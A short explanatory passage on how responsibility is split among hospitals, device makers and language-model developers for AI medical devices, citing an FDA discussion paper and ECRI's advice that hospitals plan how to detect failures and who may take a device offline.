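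Responsibility is harder to assign when a system's parts belong to different companies. A hospital may buy a device from a manufacturer that built it on another company's language model, which runs on rented servers. In its discussion paper, the FDA raises the possibility that the model's developer could file technical information directly with the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the device maker would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

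The hospital is often the only party that sees both the device's answers and the patients' outcomes. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, has urged hospitals to decide, before buying an AI device, how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take it offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).
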